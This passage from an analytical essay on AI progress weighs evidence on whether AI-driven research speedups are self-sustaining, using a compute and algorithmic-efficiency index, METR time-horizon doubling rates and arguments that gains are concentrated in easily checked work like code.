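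The index provides some evidence about the uncertain return to research. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year. Using Cunningham and colleagues' value of 6.5, that growth and a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency would together raise the index by 16 to 18 points a year. With a tenfold efficiency gain, the index would rise by 24 or 25 points. The measured rate of 14 to 16 points is much closer to the threefold estimate, which supports their finding that the loop is not yet self-sustaining. This is only a rough check, because recent growth in training compute is uncertain and the 6.5 comes from the same index.

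A model's time horizon, as METR defines it, is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half of the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version that requires 80% success.

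One doubling every four months is faster than Greenblatt's 2025 forecast, which had models reaching a one-month horizon within three years. METR put GPT-5's horizon at 214 minutes. A working month of 160 hours is about 45 times as long, or five and a half doublings, so his forecast implies one doubling every six and a half months. At one doubling every four months, models would reach that horizon in under two years.

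However, the time horizon is a noisy measure, and the recent trend covers only a few years. METR says its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least that level in early 2026, so the measure can't show whether progress sped up again later that year. Faster progress on these tasks may also have come from developers using much more RL on similar software tasks, rather than from a feedback loop.

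Developers' own figures show that models do a growing share of research work, but these figures don't measure how much sooner the next model arrives. A company could have models write nearly all of its code and still spend most of its time waiting for experiments to finish. To estimate the strength of the feedback loop, outsiders would need to know how much a more capable model adds to research output when staff and compute stay the same. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no direct evidence on this.

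### Are gains concentrated where checking is cheap?

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which helps improve algorithms, from broad capability, which is useful across the economy. The main feedback loop requires only narrow capability. Models could therefore keep getting better at making AI training more efficient while improving much more slowly at management or medicine.

Progress can also stall if models improve only some parts of training. If training has two necessary parts that cost $50 each, and models can improve only one, then making that part free would still leave a cost of $50, so efficiency could at most double. It would rise quickly at first, then level off as the other part became the main cost. Models are likely to help most with the parts that are cheap to test, such as making existing code run faster. Testing a new model design can require a large and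 expensive experiment.

Some evidence suggests that recent gains are uneven. According to The Decoder, Cambridge researcher Adam Hunt argues that models keep improving at programming and complex mathematics, while their language quality and simple logic have stagnated or become worse. He thinks RL works well for code because the rewards are clear and training data is plentiful. Hunt gives his view only about a 40% chance of being right.

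Outside software, the economic effects have been small so far. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. This is weak evidence about what models can do, since companies often take years to adopt new technology. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

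It is hard to tell whether easy checking is the main reason for the difference. Software is easy to test, but it also has huge amounts of public code, and AI companies care about it more than almost anything else. Depue would attribute its lead mostly to data. Fiction would be a useful comparison because it has plentiful data but is hard to check. If models trained on generated fiction improved as quickly as models trained on generated code, easy checking would matter less than it seems to. People would have to judge the stories, because the usual benchmarks mostly cover work that a program can grade. The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon have the same limitation, so both could overstate progress in work that is hard to check.
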